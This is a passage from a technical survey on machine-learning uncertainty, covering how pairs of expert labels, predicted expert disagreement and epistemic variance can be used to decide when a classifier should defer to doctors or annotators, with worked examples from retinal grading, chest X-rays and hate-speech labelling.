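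The number of labels needed also depends on the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Brier entropy, 4q(1 − q), contains only q and q², so two labels are enough. Shannon entropy, −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), is not a polynomial, and two labels do not determine its average. The first two bags in the table both have an average Brier entropy of 0.36, but their average Shannon entropies are 0.47 and 0.36 bits. Ahdritz and colleagues show that polynomials in q can approximate Shannon entropy, but their guarantee requires about 2.6 times as many labels per input for each halving of the permitted error. It also requires much better calibration from the model as k increases.

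Ahdritz and colleagues correct an existing model with a method simpler than fitting polynomials. They sort the inputs into groups based on the model's predictions, collect k labels for some inputs in each group, and use the observed combinations of labels as the new prediction for the whole group. The number of inputs needed depends on the number of possible combinations. For a yes-or-no question with two labels per input, their theorem requires about 1,000 inputs per group to get within 0.1 of k-th order calibration with 95% confidence. With ten classes, it requires about 8,200 inputs per group with two labels each and about 280,000 with five. They describe the number of inputs as growing like the number of classes to the power k. That is an upper limit, and for yes-or-no questions the number grows only in proportion to k.

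They tested the correction on CIFAR-10H, which has more than 50 labels per photograph. They trained an ordinary network on single labels from other photographs, then sorted the CIFAR-10H photographs into 100 groups by the network's top class and its confidence. They used half of the photographs to correct the predictions and the other half to test them. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as k increased, with a significant improvement beyond k = 2. The 5,000 photographs used for the correction averaged only 50 per group, so the method can work with far less data than its theorem requires.

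Ahdritz and colleagues also found that many photographs with mostly epistemic uncertainty showed objects from unusual angles or in tight crops, though people could identify them easily. Photographs with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were often of poor quality, but a few, such as one of a cat held by a person, looked clear and still divided the annotators.

Collecting many labels per input is realistic when crowd workers do the labelling, or when a small model learns to imitate a large one that can answer the same question repeatedly. It is impossible for outcomes that happen once, such as whether a particular patient recovers. With a fixed budget, collecting more labels per scan also means labelling fewer scans, and Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how to balance the two.

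### Measurements instead of classes

Experimental scientists often take the same measurement several times, which already gives them repeated answers. Foglia and colleagues built their pairs of wing and drone measurements from existing recordings. For each setting of the wing in the wind tunnel, they had ten seconds of readings and randomly chose 250 for the first answers and 250 for the second. For the drones, they split each recording in two. Pairs like these require no new measurements, but they may not be fully independent. A wing mounted at a slightly wrong angle would affect every reading in a recording, and the model's estimate of epistemic uncertainty would include the effect.

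For numerical answers, the total variance within a group is the average noise variance plus the variance of the true averages. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two equally common wing settings with average lifts of 10 and 14 newtons, and each measurement has a noise variance of 1. The averages have a variance of 4, so the total is 5. Two measurements of the same setting have independent noise, so their covariance is 4, which is the epistemic part of the total.

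The first experiment by Foglia and colleagues showed the problem with pairs that repeat a single measurement. They prove more generally (Theorem 2.6) that a calibrated model trained on such pairs outputs only the total uncertainty. The covariance of a number with itself is its variance, so the model in the example would output 5 instead of 4. The same happens with yes-or-no labels, where copying each label in case A produces only 00 and 11, as in case B.

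The covariance is narrower than the table of pair probabilities for classes because it concerns only the average answer. For example, a model may be unable to tell steady air from gusty air. If the average lift is the same in both but the readings vary more in gusty air, the covariance is zero even though the model does not know the true answer distribution.

### Train on pairs or correct the model afterwards?

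Training on pairs has an advantage over correcting an existing model because it can separate inputs for which that model gives the same outputs. In the earlier example, the ensemble gave the same outputs to scans from cases A and B. Suppose the ambiguous scans are blurred and the clear ones are sharp. A pair predictor could learn that doctors often disagree about blurred scans and always agree about sharp ones, even if it never learned to read the sharp ones. Its variance estimate would then be 0 for the blurred scans and 0.25 for the sharp ones, so the hospital would know which to refer. A correction based only on the ensemble's outputs would give both kinds a variance of 0.125.

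Correcting the model afterwards makes more sense if retraining is too expensive or the hospital can afford only a few pairs. For predictions near 0.5, the average product of residuals from n held-out pairs has a standard error of about 0.25/√n. With 400 pairs, that is 0.0125, which is enough to tell case A from case B or to detect a badly overconfident model, such as one that reports a variance of 0.01 when the true value is 0.05. Confirming that a very accurate model's variance is as low as 0.0005 would take about a million pairs.

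A hospital that trains on pairs should also hold some back for calibration, because a pair predictor can be overconfident. Calibration is harder for models that write free text, because Algorithm 1 and second-order Platt scaling work only for yes-or-no questions, and the grouping method of Ahdritz and colleagues needs a short list of possible answers.

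## Can a model predict expert disagreement directly?

A hospital with two labels per scan could also train a model to predict a simpler target, whether the two doctors disagreed. The disagreement rate d is the probability that two independently drawn experts give different answers to the same input. A model that predicts d from the image can flag a scan for a second opinion before any doctor has read it.

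Predicting expert disagreement directly is an older idea than pair prediction. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) applied it to eye disease in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*. They were mainly concerned with unreliable readings by doctors, not by models. In one study they cite, of 280 referred patients, the referral diagnosis exactly matched the final one in only 12% of cases and differed significantly in 21%.

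### Grading photographs of the retina

The data were photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors grade these photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease and a leading cause of blindness. Grades run from 1 (no disease) to 5 (the most advanced form), and patients graded 3 or above need to see a specialist. Most photographs had one to three grades, each from a different doctor. On more than 20% of the photographs, the doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a specialist.

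For each photograph with at least two grades, Raghu and colleagues calculated a disagreement score:

1 − (sum of the squared shares of doctors who gave each grade)

They called disagreement "high" if the score was above 0.3. Two doctors who disagree produce a score of 0.5, and a two-to-one split among three doctors produces 0.44, so for most photographs the target was whether the doctors were unanimous. A second target used the variance of the grades, which counts a gap between grades 1 and 4 more heavily than a gap between 1 and 2.

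The researchers compared two ways of predicting these targets. In the direct method, a network learns to predict "high" or "low" disagreement from the photograph. In the indirect method, a classifier learns to predict the share of doctors who would choose each grade, and the user then calculates the disagreement score or variance from its output. For a yes-or-no question, ranking inputs from highest to lowest calculated disagreement score gives the same order as ranking them from least to most confident, so the indirect method is close to using an ordinary confidence score.

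### Why the classifier overstates disagreement

The scans from earlier sections show the difference. If the true probability of "cast" for a scan is q, two doctors disagree about it with probability 2q(1 − q). Over a group of scans that the model cannot tell apart, the disagreement rate is

d = average of 2q(1 − q)

A model trained on disagreement can learn this average. A classifier learns only m, the average of q, and calculating disagreement from it as 2m(1 − m) can give a very different result. In case B (clear scans the model can't tell apart), m is 0.5, so the formula gives a disagreement rate of 50%, although the doctors never disagree.

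Raghu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that this error always goes in the same direction. The curve 2q(1 − q) bends downward, so by Jensen's inequality its value at the average q is at least as high as its average value. The same holds for variance, entropy and any other concave measure of spread. They attribute the gap to information that doctors have and the model lacks, such as the patient's medical history. The inequality also applies when the information is in the image but the model has not learned to use it.

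The theorem compares the size of ideal predictors' estimates, but choosing patients for review requires only ranking them correctly by expected disagreement. A classifier that overstated disagreement by the same amount for every patient would select the same patients as the direct method.

The order does get worse if the missing information matters more for some inputs than for others. Raghu and colleagues give an example in which each input is a point on a line, drawn from one of two bell curves centred on −1 and 1. The experts see the point, but the model sees only its distance from zero. The distance provides no information about which answer is more likely, so the classifier has to predict 50% for every point, which implies the same disagreement everywhere. But the experts disagree half the time at zero and only about 3.5% of the time at a distance of 2. The direct method can learn this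 pattern because the distance determines the disagreement rate.

In another experiment, Raghu and colleagues blurred ordinary photographs and made the labels noisier as the blur increased. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-disagreement image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-disagreement one. Guessing gives 50%. On photographs of house numbers, the direct method had an AUC of 88.0%, compared with 75.8% for the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the AUCs were 85.3% and 79.1%.

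No information was hidden from the model in this experiment, so the theorem does not explain the gain. The two networks appeared to use different features of the images. A plausible explanation is that a network trained on disagreement learns to detect blur, which is less useful for classification.

### Results with doctors

The table shows the AUCs on retinal photographs from patients who were not in the training data.

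| Target | Basic classifier | Improved classifier | Best direct method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 73.4% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Variance of grades | 70.6% | 70.6% | 74.8% |

The direct method did better on both targets, but part of its advantage on disagreement came from details of training. The improved classifier added a small network that used the basic classifier's internal features, trained only on photographs with several grades, and had its probabilities recalibrated. These changes reduced the gap from 4.7 percentage points to 1.5.

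The best direct models also relied on the classifier's internal features, because there were too few photographs with several grades to train a large network from scratch. When Raghu and colleagues gave the direct method only the scores from the classifier's last layer, its AUC for disagreement fell to 75.9%. The internal features apparently contain information about disagreement that is missing from the final prediction.

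Doctors may disagree even when none of them has made a mistake that more careful reading would correct. Raghu and colleagues therefore ran a second test on photographs that usually had more than ten individual grades, mostly from specialists. For each photograph, three doctors also graded it separately and then discussed it until they reached a consensus. The models had to predict whether the typical individual grade differed from the consensus.

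When the typical grade was the majority vote, the best direct model had an AUC of 81.0% and the best classifier 79.0%. On the more practical question of whether the patient needed a specialist, the AUCs were 86.2% and 85.5%. The differences are small but consistent, since each of the four direct models beat all four classifier-based scores on all five measures.

The researchers also ranked the photographs by the average distance between the individual grades and the consensus. The best direct model's ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with this ranking, and the best classifier's had a correlation of 0.66. For comparison, the researchers ranked the photographs using the grades of a few randomly chosen doctors. Four doctors gave a correlation of 0.64 and five gave 0.68, so the direct model did about as well as five doctors. The doctors had an advantage, because their ranking used the distance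 between their grades and the consensus, which the models were not given.

These tests measured only how well a model finds photographs that doctors grade unreliably, while an abstention rule needs to find the photographs that the model itself would grade wrongly.

### From disagreement to the model's ignorance

A short calculation connects the disagreement rate to the variance V that a pair predictor reports. For a yes-or-no question, the total uncertainty m(1 − m) is the sum of the aleatoric part, which is the average of q(1 − q), and the epistemic part, V. The aleatoric part is half the disagreement rate, because d is the average of 2q(1 − q). Subtracting it from the total gives

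V = m(1 − m) − d/2

For the bag of coins that land heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, the model predicts heads with probability 0.5, so m(1 − m) is 0.25. Two tosses of the same coin differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so d/2 is 0.09. Subtracting d/2 from m(1 − m) gives 0.16, which matches the pair covariance calculated earlier.

According to the identity, the classifier's implied disagreement rate, 2m(1 − m), exceeds the real rate by 2V. Raghu and colleagues treat this bias as a reason to avoid the indirect method. But V is also the quantity that Johnson and colleagues use to decide when a model should abstain.

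With more than two possible answers, the same argument gives

sum of V over all answers = 1 − (sum of the squared predicted probabilities) − d

Suppose a model gives each of three answers a probability of 1/3, but the experts are unanimous on every input. The squared probabilities add up to 1/3 and d is 0, so the variances add up to 2/3. If the experts were instead split evenly among the three answers on every input, d would be 2/3 and the variances would be zero.

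For a yes-or-no question, a hospital can therefore estimate V for a group of scans by counting only the "cast" labels and the scans on which the two doctors disagree. It can compute both the disagreement rate and the pair covariance from the same paired labels.

When the identity is applied to a trained model, d must count only pairs of different doctors. The disagreement score of Raghu and colleagues allows the same doctor's grade to be drawn twice, so its average is half of d with two grades per photograph and two thirds of d with three. Using this score in the formula without a correction would make V too large. Their direct models also learned to separate "high" from "low" disagreement, so these outputs would need recalibration before they could serve as estimates of d.

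Second, m and d must describe the same group of scans. Suppose one network predicts a 20% chance of "cast" for a large group, and a second network trained on disagreement identifies a subgroup in which doctors are evenly split. For that subgroup, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.5/2 = −0.09, but a variance can't be negative. The true squared gap between the predicted 20% and the subgroup's 50% is 0.3² = 0.09. A pair predictor avoids this mismatch by calculating both m and d from the same table of pair probabilities.

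### What each number should trigger

A high disagreement rate means the input is ambiguous, while a high pair covariance means the model doesn't know what the experts would say about it. The table applies this distinction to the earlier groups of scans and to a group the model has learned well, where for each scan 98% of doctors would order a cast.

| Group | m | d | V | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
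| Clear and learned | 98% | 4% | 0 | Answer "cast" |
| A: ambiguous scans | 50% | 50% | 0 | Report the even split, and use a panel or more information if someone must decide |
| B: clear scans the model cannot tell apart | 50% | 0% | 0.25 | Abstain and ask any one doctor |
| Mixed | 60% | 16% | 0.16 | Abstain and ask a doctor, whose answer a second doctor would share 84% of the time |

Using only predicted disagreement to choose scans for review would be dangerous in case B. The doctors never disagree about these scans, so these scans would be the last chosen for review, and the model would answer all of them and get half wrong.

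The two signals also require different amounts of expert time. One doctor is enough when V is high and d is low, but when d is high, the hospital may need several readings, a discussion or another test. Discussion can settle some of these cases. In an example from Raghu and colleagues, doctors gave a photograph widely different grades individually, then agreed after discussion that it showed no retinopathy. Their initial disagreement was aleatoric because it was a spread in independent answers, but it was not permanent.

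For a yes-or-no question, the two signals cannot both be at their highest for the same group. V and d/2 add up to m(1 − m), which is at most 0.25, so if the disagreement rate d is 50%, the epistemic uncertainty V must be zero. Predicting a 50% rate therefore implies certainty that the experts are evenly split.

### Is disagreement predictable outside eye disease?

Predicting disagreement works only if something in the input indicates where it will occur. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) collected readings of 50,312 chest X-rays from 501 radiologists in 71 countries, with 2 to 36 readers per image. They trained a model on these readings to predict, from images and text, how much radiologists would disagree with one another and with an AI system.

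On 300 held-out images, the average observed disagreement between radiologists was 31.8% and the average predicted disagreement was 36.0%. A model that predicted 36% for every image would have the same average, so the similar averages do not show that the model can identify which images radiologists disagree on. Predicting disagreement between a doctor and an AI system is more relevant to deciding when to abstain. If the AI gives a single answer, its rate of disagreement with a randomly chosen doctor is its error rate against individual labels, which reflects both gaps in the AI's knowledge and differences among the doctors.

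Results on written medical answers were much weaker. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's response to a health question met a particular criterion. At least two physicians judged each of the 29,511 cases, and they disagreed in 22.5% of them.

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which cases experts would disagree on. A model that used simple features, such as the length of the response and the wording of the criterion, had an AUC of 0.58. One that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, had an AUC of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. They contrast these results with the 0.78 that Raghu and colleagues achieved on retinal photographs, and suggest that disagreement may be easier to predict in standardized image grading than in open-ended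 medical questions.

However, the two studies differ in more than the type of task. Raghu and colleagues used a network trained on the images, while Borgohain and Mariathas used simple models on top of fixed, general-purpose features. About 94% of the HealthBench cases also had only two physicians, so a case on which physicians would disagree 40% of the time appears unanimous more often than not. This limits the AUC of even a perfect predictor.

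Borgohain and Mariathas had more success with question labels assigned by other physicians. The disagreement rate was 28.0% for questions with missing context or ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13.2% for questions with no marked uncertainty and 13.4% for questions where the medicine itself was ambiguous but no information was missing. The physicians whose disagreement was measured were judging responses, not diagnosing patients, so they may have agreed that an uncertain answer was right when the medicine was uncertain.

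This suggests that if physicians disagree because the question leaves out the patient's age or medication, a system that predicts the disagreement should ask for that information before paying for more opinions. But the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### Predicting each annotator's answer

Another approach is to predict what each expert would say and measure how much the predictions differ. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) tried this on 27,665 social-media posts, each labelled for hate speech by at least three of 18 annotators.

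The main model has one shared network that processes the post and 18 small output layers, or heads, one for each annotator. Each head trains only on the posts its annotator labelled. For a new post, each head predicts "hate" or "not hate". The model's answer is the majority prediction, and its measure of uncertainty is the variance of the predictions. If 7 of the 18 heads predict "hate", the variance is (7/18) × (11/18), or about 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25.

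This variance correlated more strongly with the annotators' actual disagreement than two common measures did. One was the probability from a classifier trained on majority votes. The other was Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and measures how much its predictions change. The results were similar in a second dataset with 82 annotators and six emotions, where the heads did better on every emotion except joy. (They also did better on joy when the researchers excluded annotators with few labels.)

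Separate heads may not be necessary if only disagreement matters. On the hate-speech data, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also trained a single model to predict disagreement directly, as Raghu and colleagues did. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual disagreement, about the same as for the heads. But the heads also show which annotator holds which view, and their majority vote predicted the annotators' majority slightly better than the ordinary classifier did, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 59.5 compared with 57.3. Training the heads took about 22 minutes, compared with 20.5 for the ordinary classifier.

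The variance also gave some warning of errors, averaging 0.049 when the model matched the majority vote and 0.170 when it did not. Much of this difference comes from the many harmless posts that the model correctly and unanimously passed, which averaged 0.040. Hateful posts that the model missed averaged 0.141, so a "not hate" answer with high variance deserves review. The variance was less informative when the model answered "hate", averaging 0.140 for correct answers and 0.199 for false alarms. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did not report how many errors a confidence score would have caught at the same coverage.

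The spread between heads is an estimate of disagreement, so it shares the weakness of d. If the shared network represents a slang term incorrectly, all 18 heads may be wrong in the same way, and their variance will be zero. The spread can also miss disagreement. Suppose each annotator would call a post hateful with probability 0.6. Every head would then predict "hate", so the variance would again be zero, although two annotators would disagree about the post 48% of the time.

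### Adding predicted agreement to a confidence score

Some researchers use predicted agreement for purposes other than abstention. In *Learn2Agree*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021) used it to adjust a classifier's answers about bone X-rays and the movements of people with chronic pain. The adjusted answers agreed more with the annotators, but no case went to an expert for review. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) builds on the work of Raghu and colleagues but uses the amount of disagreement to weight each error when testing a classifier.

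A more direct test of abstention comes from Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026), in *RA-DPO*, published in August. They trained language models to detect sexism in social-media posts and to abstain when a reliability score was too low:

reliability = α × (model's confidence) + β × (annotator agreement) + γ × (1 − token uncertainty)

Agreement is the share of annotators who chose the majority label. Token uncertainty comes from a separate language model's probabilities for individual pieces of text. The researchers set the three weights by testing how well each term predicted correct answers on posts other than the ones they later scored.

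The annotators' agreement on a new post is unknown, so the researchers trained another model to predict it from the text. Its predictions correlated only weakly with the real agreement (0.35). The researchers then tested the score with real agreement, predicted agreement, and no agreement term.

The main tests used 692 English and Spanish posts, each labeled by six annotators. The table shows the accuracy of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o when they answered the highest-scoring half of the posts. One version had no extra training, and one had ordinary fine-tuning on the majority labels. The other two were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. For one of these, RA-DPO, the training data also included each post twice if at least five of its six annotators agreed.

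| Version | Confidence alone | Score without agreement | Score with predicted agreement | Score with real agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 87.0% | 77.5% | 83.5% | 87.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.1% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 96.5% |
| Standard DPO | 87.6% | 83.5% | 86.7% | 92.2% |
| RA-DPO | 87.9% | 85.3% | 88.7% | 96.2% |

Real agreement helped every version and raised RA-DPO's accuracy by more than 8 percentage points over confidence alone. But this setting is unrealistic because the same six annotators determine both the agreement and the correct label. When they split three to three, the model has no majority to predict. Abstaining on these posts removes many errors, but a deployed system would not have access to the split.

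With predicted agreement, the score beat confidence alone only for RA-DPO, by just 0.9 points, or about three of the 346 posts that the model answered. Confidence alone was better for the other three versions. The best result without any annotator labels at test time was 95.1%, from the model with ordinary fine-tuning, using its own confidence.

The token-uncertainty term, not predicted agreement, caused the poor scores. Including predicted agreement improved all four versions, and without it the score was worse than confidence alone every time. A score that combined only confidence and predicted agreement would be a fairer test of whether predicted disagreement helps.

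The researchers repeated the tests with two smaller models of 3 billion parameters each and added a second dataset of 20,000 English posts. For both RA-DPO and standard DPO, confidence alone beat the full score in all four combinations of model and dataset, even when the score used real agreement. For RA-DPO on the original posts, for example, confidence alone reached 78.3% and 79.8% with the two models at 50% coverage, compared with 67.6% and 69.7% for the full score. Wang and colleagues advise anyone using such a model to compare the full score with confidence alone on held-out data before adopting the score.

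In the second dataset, trained annotators supplied three labels per post and an expert decided the final label, so the annotators' agreement had less influence on what counted as correct. On this dataset, predicted agreement did as well as or better than real agreement for most versions. With three annotators, real agreement has only two levels, unanimous and two to one, while a prediction can rank posts more finely.

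Agreement can identify posts on which the annotators are divided, but not posts that the model misreads while the annotators all agree. The six labels per post would also allow an estimate of V, which is meant to find those errors. The RA-DPO score does not include V, so only its confidence and token-uncertainty terms can flag such posts.

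## When do these signals beat confidence scores at finding unreliable predictions?

A trained pair predictor gives a hospital three scores for each answer: the confidence score p₁, the cheat-corrected variance V and the cheat-corrected confidence C. The best score for deciding when to abstain depends on what the hospital counts as an error. It might count an answer as wrong if the next doctor would write a different label, if most doctors would, or if no doctor would give that answer. If the model is calibrated, no score computed from its output predicts mismatches with the next doctor's label better than p₁. V and C can help with the other two kinds of error.

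### The next doctor's label

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the best abstention rule for someone who knows the true answer distribution, p(y|x). Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and abstaining has a loss of c. The expected loss of giving answer y is then the probability that it doesn't match the next label, 1 − p(y|x). The most likely answer has the lowest expected loss, so Chow's rule is to give that answer if its expected loss is below c, meaning its probability is above 1 − c, and otherwise to abstain.

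If c is 0.2, the model answers "cast" when the probability of "cast" is above 0.8, answers "no cast" when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact value beyond the threshold makes no difference, so the model answers "cast" at both 0.88 and 0.96.

Some users would rather fix the coverage or the tolerable error rate than set a penalty for abstaining. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives the best rules for both cases. When coverage is fixed, the model should answer the scans with the highest top probabilities, because swapping one of them for a scan with a lower top probability would increase the expected number of errors.

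Chow's rule needs correct probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off. If a model can't distinguish between some scans, its probabilities may be wrong for individual scans. If the model is calibrated, its predictions still give the correct error rate for those scans as a group, whether doctors are split on every scan or the group mixes two kinds of clear scan.

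### What the reported spread adds

Hoarau (2026) makes this argument in *Can We Trust Our Models?* for models that report a distribution of probabilities, such as ensembles. The mean of these probabilities is the prediction, and their variance is the reported epistemic uncertainty. Hoarau calls such a model epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same report, the share of "cast" labels equals the report's mean.

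His Theorem 2 states that the spread of such a report adds no information about the label beyond the mean. This follows almost directly from the definition. If narrow reports and wide reports both have a mean of 0.8, 80% of the labels in each group are "cast".

A calibrated pair predictor meets the same condition, because each of its groups contains inputs with the same full table of pair probabilities. One in five answers with a p₁ of 0.8 will fail to match the next label, whether V is 0 or 0.1. So no rule based on V or C can achieve a lower selective risk on new labels than a threshold on p₁ at the same coverage.

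Ordinary calibration is a weaker condition, so variance can still improve on a calibrated confidence score. Suppose a model gives 200 scans a confidence of 0.8. It is wrong on 10 of the 100 scans with a low reported variance and on 30 of the 100 with a high one. The overall error rate is 20%, as calibration requires. The confidence score can't separate the two groups because it is the same for every scan, but abstaining on the high-variance group would cut the error rate on the rest to 10%.

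A hospital can check for this with one label per scan by comparing the error rates of scans that have the same confidence but different variances. If the rates differ, it can use both scores to fit a new probability, which is a better confidence score. The variance adds nothing further to this new score.

Hoarau also proposes a metric, the expected epistemic calibration error. It sorts inputs into bins according to the predictions of all the networks in the ensemble. In each bin, it compares the reported variance with the average squared distance between the networks' predictions and the share of "cast" labels. This looks like a test of the variance, but Hoarau's proof shows that it tests only the mean. Let r be the share of "cast" labels, m the mean prediction and φ the prediction of one network. Then

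average of (r − φ)² = (r − m)² + reported variance

Subtracting the reported variance leaves (r − m)², whatever the variance was.

For example, suppose half the networks in an ensemble predict 0.3 and half predict 0.7 for every scan, both in case A, where the scans are ambiguous, and in case B, where the scans are clear but the model can't tell them apart. The reported variance is 0.04 in both cases. Half the labels are "cast" in both, so the average squared distance is also 0.04 and the metric is zero. But the true squared gap between the mean prediction and the doctors' probabilities is 0 in case A and 0.25 in case B, so the reported variance is wrong in both.

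No metric computed from one label per scan could have detected this. The second-order calibration error of Ciosek and colleagues, which requires pairs, would be 0.04 in case A and 0.21 in case B. Hoarau acknowledges that he averages the true probability over inputs with the same report instead of using each input's own. A low value of his metric is therefore a reason to trust the confidence score for errors on the next label, but it does not show that the variance is correct.

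### A 60% prediction with two meanings

The scores differ when the hospital cares about the majority answer among doctors rather than the next doctor's answer. The table shows three groups of scans for which a calibrated model answers "cast".

| Group | Confidence | V | Errors against the next label | Errors against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous: 60% of doctors would order a cast for each scan | 0.60 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
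| Clear but confused: all doctors would for 60% of scans, none for the rest | 0.60 | 0.24 | 40% | 40% |
| Mostly learned: all doctors would for 90% of scans, none for the rest | 0.90 | 0.09 | 10% | 10% |

Only V separates the first two groups. The answer "cast" agrees with the majority on every ambiguous scan but contradicts every doctor on 40% of the confused ones.

The third group shows that the scores can also conflict. If the groups are equally large and the model may answer only a third of the scans, a confidence threshold selects the mostly learned group, where 10% of the answers are wrong by either standard. A threshold on V selects the ambiguous group, where every answer matches the majority but 40% fail to match the next label. V therefore does better when errors are counted against the majority, and confidence does better when they are counted against the next label.

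V does not perfectly predict whether an answer matches the majority view either. If the true probability of "cast" is 0.45 for half of the scans in a group and 0.65 for the other half, V is only 0.01, yet the answer "cast" goes against the majority on the first half. In another group, the true probability is 0.6 for half of the scans and 1 for the rest. V is higher, at 0.04, but "cast" is always the majority view.

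To rank these groups correctly, the hospital also needs to know how far the prediction is from one half. The earlier bound from Cantelli's inequality, with t set to 0.5, combines the two quantities. If the predicted probability m is above 0.5, the share of scans on which "cast" lacks a majority is at most

V / (V + (m − 0.5)²)

This gives 0.80 for the group with the lower V and 0.31 for the other, which is the right order.

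### Counting errors after a referral

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention. That is unrealistic if abstaining means sending a scan to a doctor whose answer the hospital judges by the same standard as the model's.

The ambiguous scans and the confused scans both have a confidence of 0.60. On the ambiguous scans, the model fails to match the next label 40% of the time. Two doctors disagree on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of these scans, so a referral would make the results slightly worse. On the confused scans, a referral cuts the error rate from 40% to zero.

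In general, a referral replaces the model's error rate, 1 − m, with the disagreement rate between doctors, d. Using the earlier identity V = m(1 − m) − d/2, the reduction in errors is

(1 − m) − d = (1 − m)(1 − 2m) + 2V

for a model that answers "cast" with m of at least 0.5. At any given confidence, the benefit of a referral therefore grows with V. When m is 0.5, it is simply 2V, which is also the benefit (before costs) in the clinic that Ciosek and colleagues simulated. So V can improve on confidence even for errors on the next label, provided the hospital counts the errors of the model and the doctors together.

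### Sentences with the same probability

Free-text answers rarely need to match the next expert's exact words. Suppose a model is given three questions. On the first, it assigns all its probability to the correct answer, divided evenly among 100 phrasings that experts use equally often. On the second, it divides its probability evenly among 100 different answers, although every expert would give the same one in the same words. On the third, it divides its probability evenly among ten answers with ten phrasings each. In all three cases, each possible sentence has a probability of 0.01.

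| Question | p₁ | p₂ | C | Chance that no expert would give the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact, 100 phrasings | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0% |
| Unknown fact, 100 candidates | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Ten candidates, ten phrasings each | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 90% |

A threshold on the sentence's probability treats all three questions alike. They are alike if we judge by exact wording, because any sentence has a 99% chance of differing from the next expert's. But if an error is a sentence that no expert would give, C ranks the three questions perfectly.

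A confidence score can match this if it is computed over meanings instead of sentences. Adding the probabilities of all phrasings of one candidate gives 1, 0.01 and 0.10, the same as C. This method requires grouping sentences by meaning more reliably than the π experiment did.

### Total uncertainty usually wins on single labels

Most published comparisons count errors against one label per input. By the argument above, epistemic uncertainty on its own should do worse than confidence in these tests, because it misses errors caused by ambiguity.

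The results of Jürgens and colleagues on mass spectra fit this prediction. Their system ranks candidate molecules for each spectrum and estimates uncertainty with an ensemble of five networks. They compare abstention scores by the area under the risk–coverage curve, rescaled so that 0 is a perfect ranking of the predictions and 1 is abstaining at random. The rescaling removes the effect of the system's high overall error rate. The system ranked the correct molecule first for only 13% of the spectra and in the top 20 for 48%.

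| Score | Error: correct molecule not first | Error: correct molecule not in top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.347 | 0.359 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 0.364 | 0.407 |
| Confidence in first candidate | 0.366 | 0.498 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.438 | 0.485 |
| Variation in ranks across networks | 0.473 | 0.324 |
| Number of candidates | 0.548 | 0.390 |

When only the first candidate counted, confidence performed almost as well as the best score, and epistemic uncertainty was clearly worse. When the correct molecule could be anywhere in the top 20, the best score was how much the ranks of the top 20 candidates varied from one network to another. Confidence was less suitable here because it measures certainty about the first candidate only. Even the number of candidates, which requires no model, beat confidence, presumably because a correct molecule is more likely to make the top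 20 when there are few candidates.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) finds the same order for models that predict numbers. Its results for the logarithmic score, averaged over several datasets, use a measure for which lower is better. Total uncertainty scored 0.321 to 0.327, depending on how the researchers estimated it, while aleatoric uncertainty scored 0.327 to 0.357 and epistemic uncertainty 0.397 to 0.400.

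Two other papers, *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) and *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), offer a general explanation, arguing that the measure of uncertainty should suit the loss used to score the answers. If every wrong answer counts as 1 and every right one as 0, the matching measure of total uncertainty is 1 minus the top probability, and using it to decide when to abstain gives Chow's rule.

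None of this evidence shows that V from a pair predictor is a poor signal. Jürgens and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty by how much the networks in an ensemble disagreed, which can miss errors that all the networks share. But even an exact value of V would be the wrong score for ranking errors on single labels.

### A win for disagreement among models

Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, report a case in which disagreement did beat confidence. The disagreement was among models, not experts. They start with a dataset in which some labels are wrong and assume that they know how likely each kind of mistake is. Their method has three steps:

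1. Draw a plausible set of mistakes and reverse them to get a corrected dataset.
2. Train a new model on the corrected dataset, then repeat both steps to get a collection of models.
3. For a new input, compute the share of these models that disagree with the original model, and abstain if the share is too high.

The researchers tested the method on 992 laboratory experiments that looked for enhancers, stretches of DNA that regulate genes. The original model, a logistic regression with 13 features, was meant to pick experiments likely to succeed. When each rule abstained on 20% of the experiments, the share of chosen experiments that succeeded was 10.7% higher with disagreement than with confidence.

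Nagaraj and colleagues do not say whether 10.7% is a difference in percentage points or a relative gain. If the hit rate using confidence was 50%, the hit rate using disagreement would be 60.7% in the first case and about 55.4% in the second. The test was also small. If they held out a fifth of the data, as in their clinical experiments, each rule had at most about 160 experiments left after abstaining. A hit rate measured on 160 experiments has a standard error of up to 4 percentage points, so chance could explain part of the gain.

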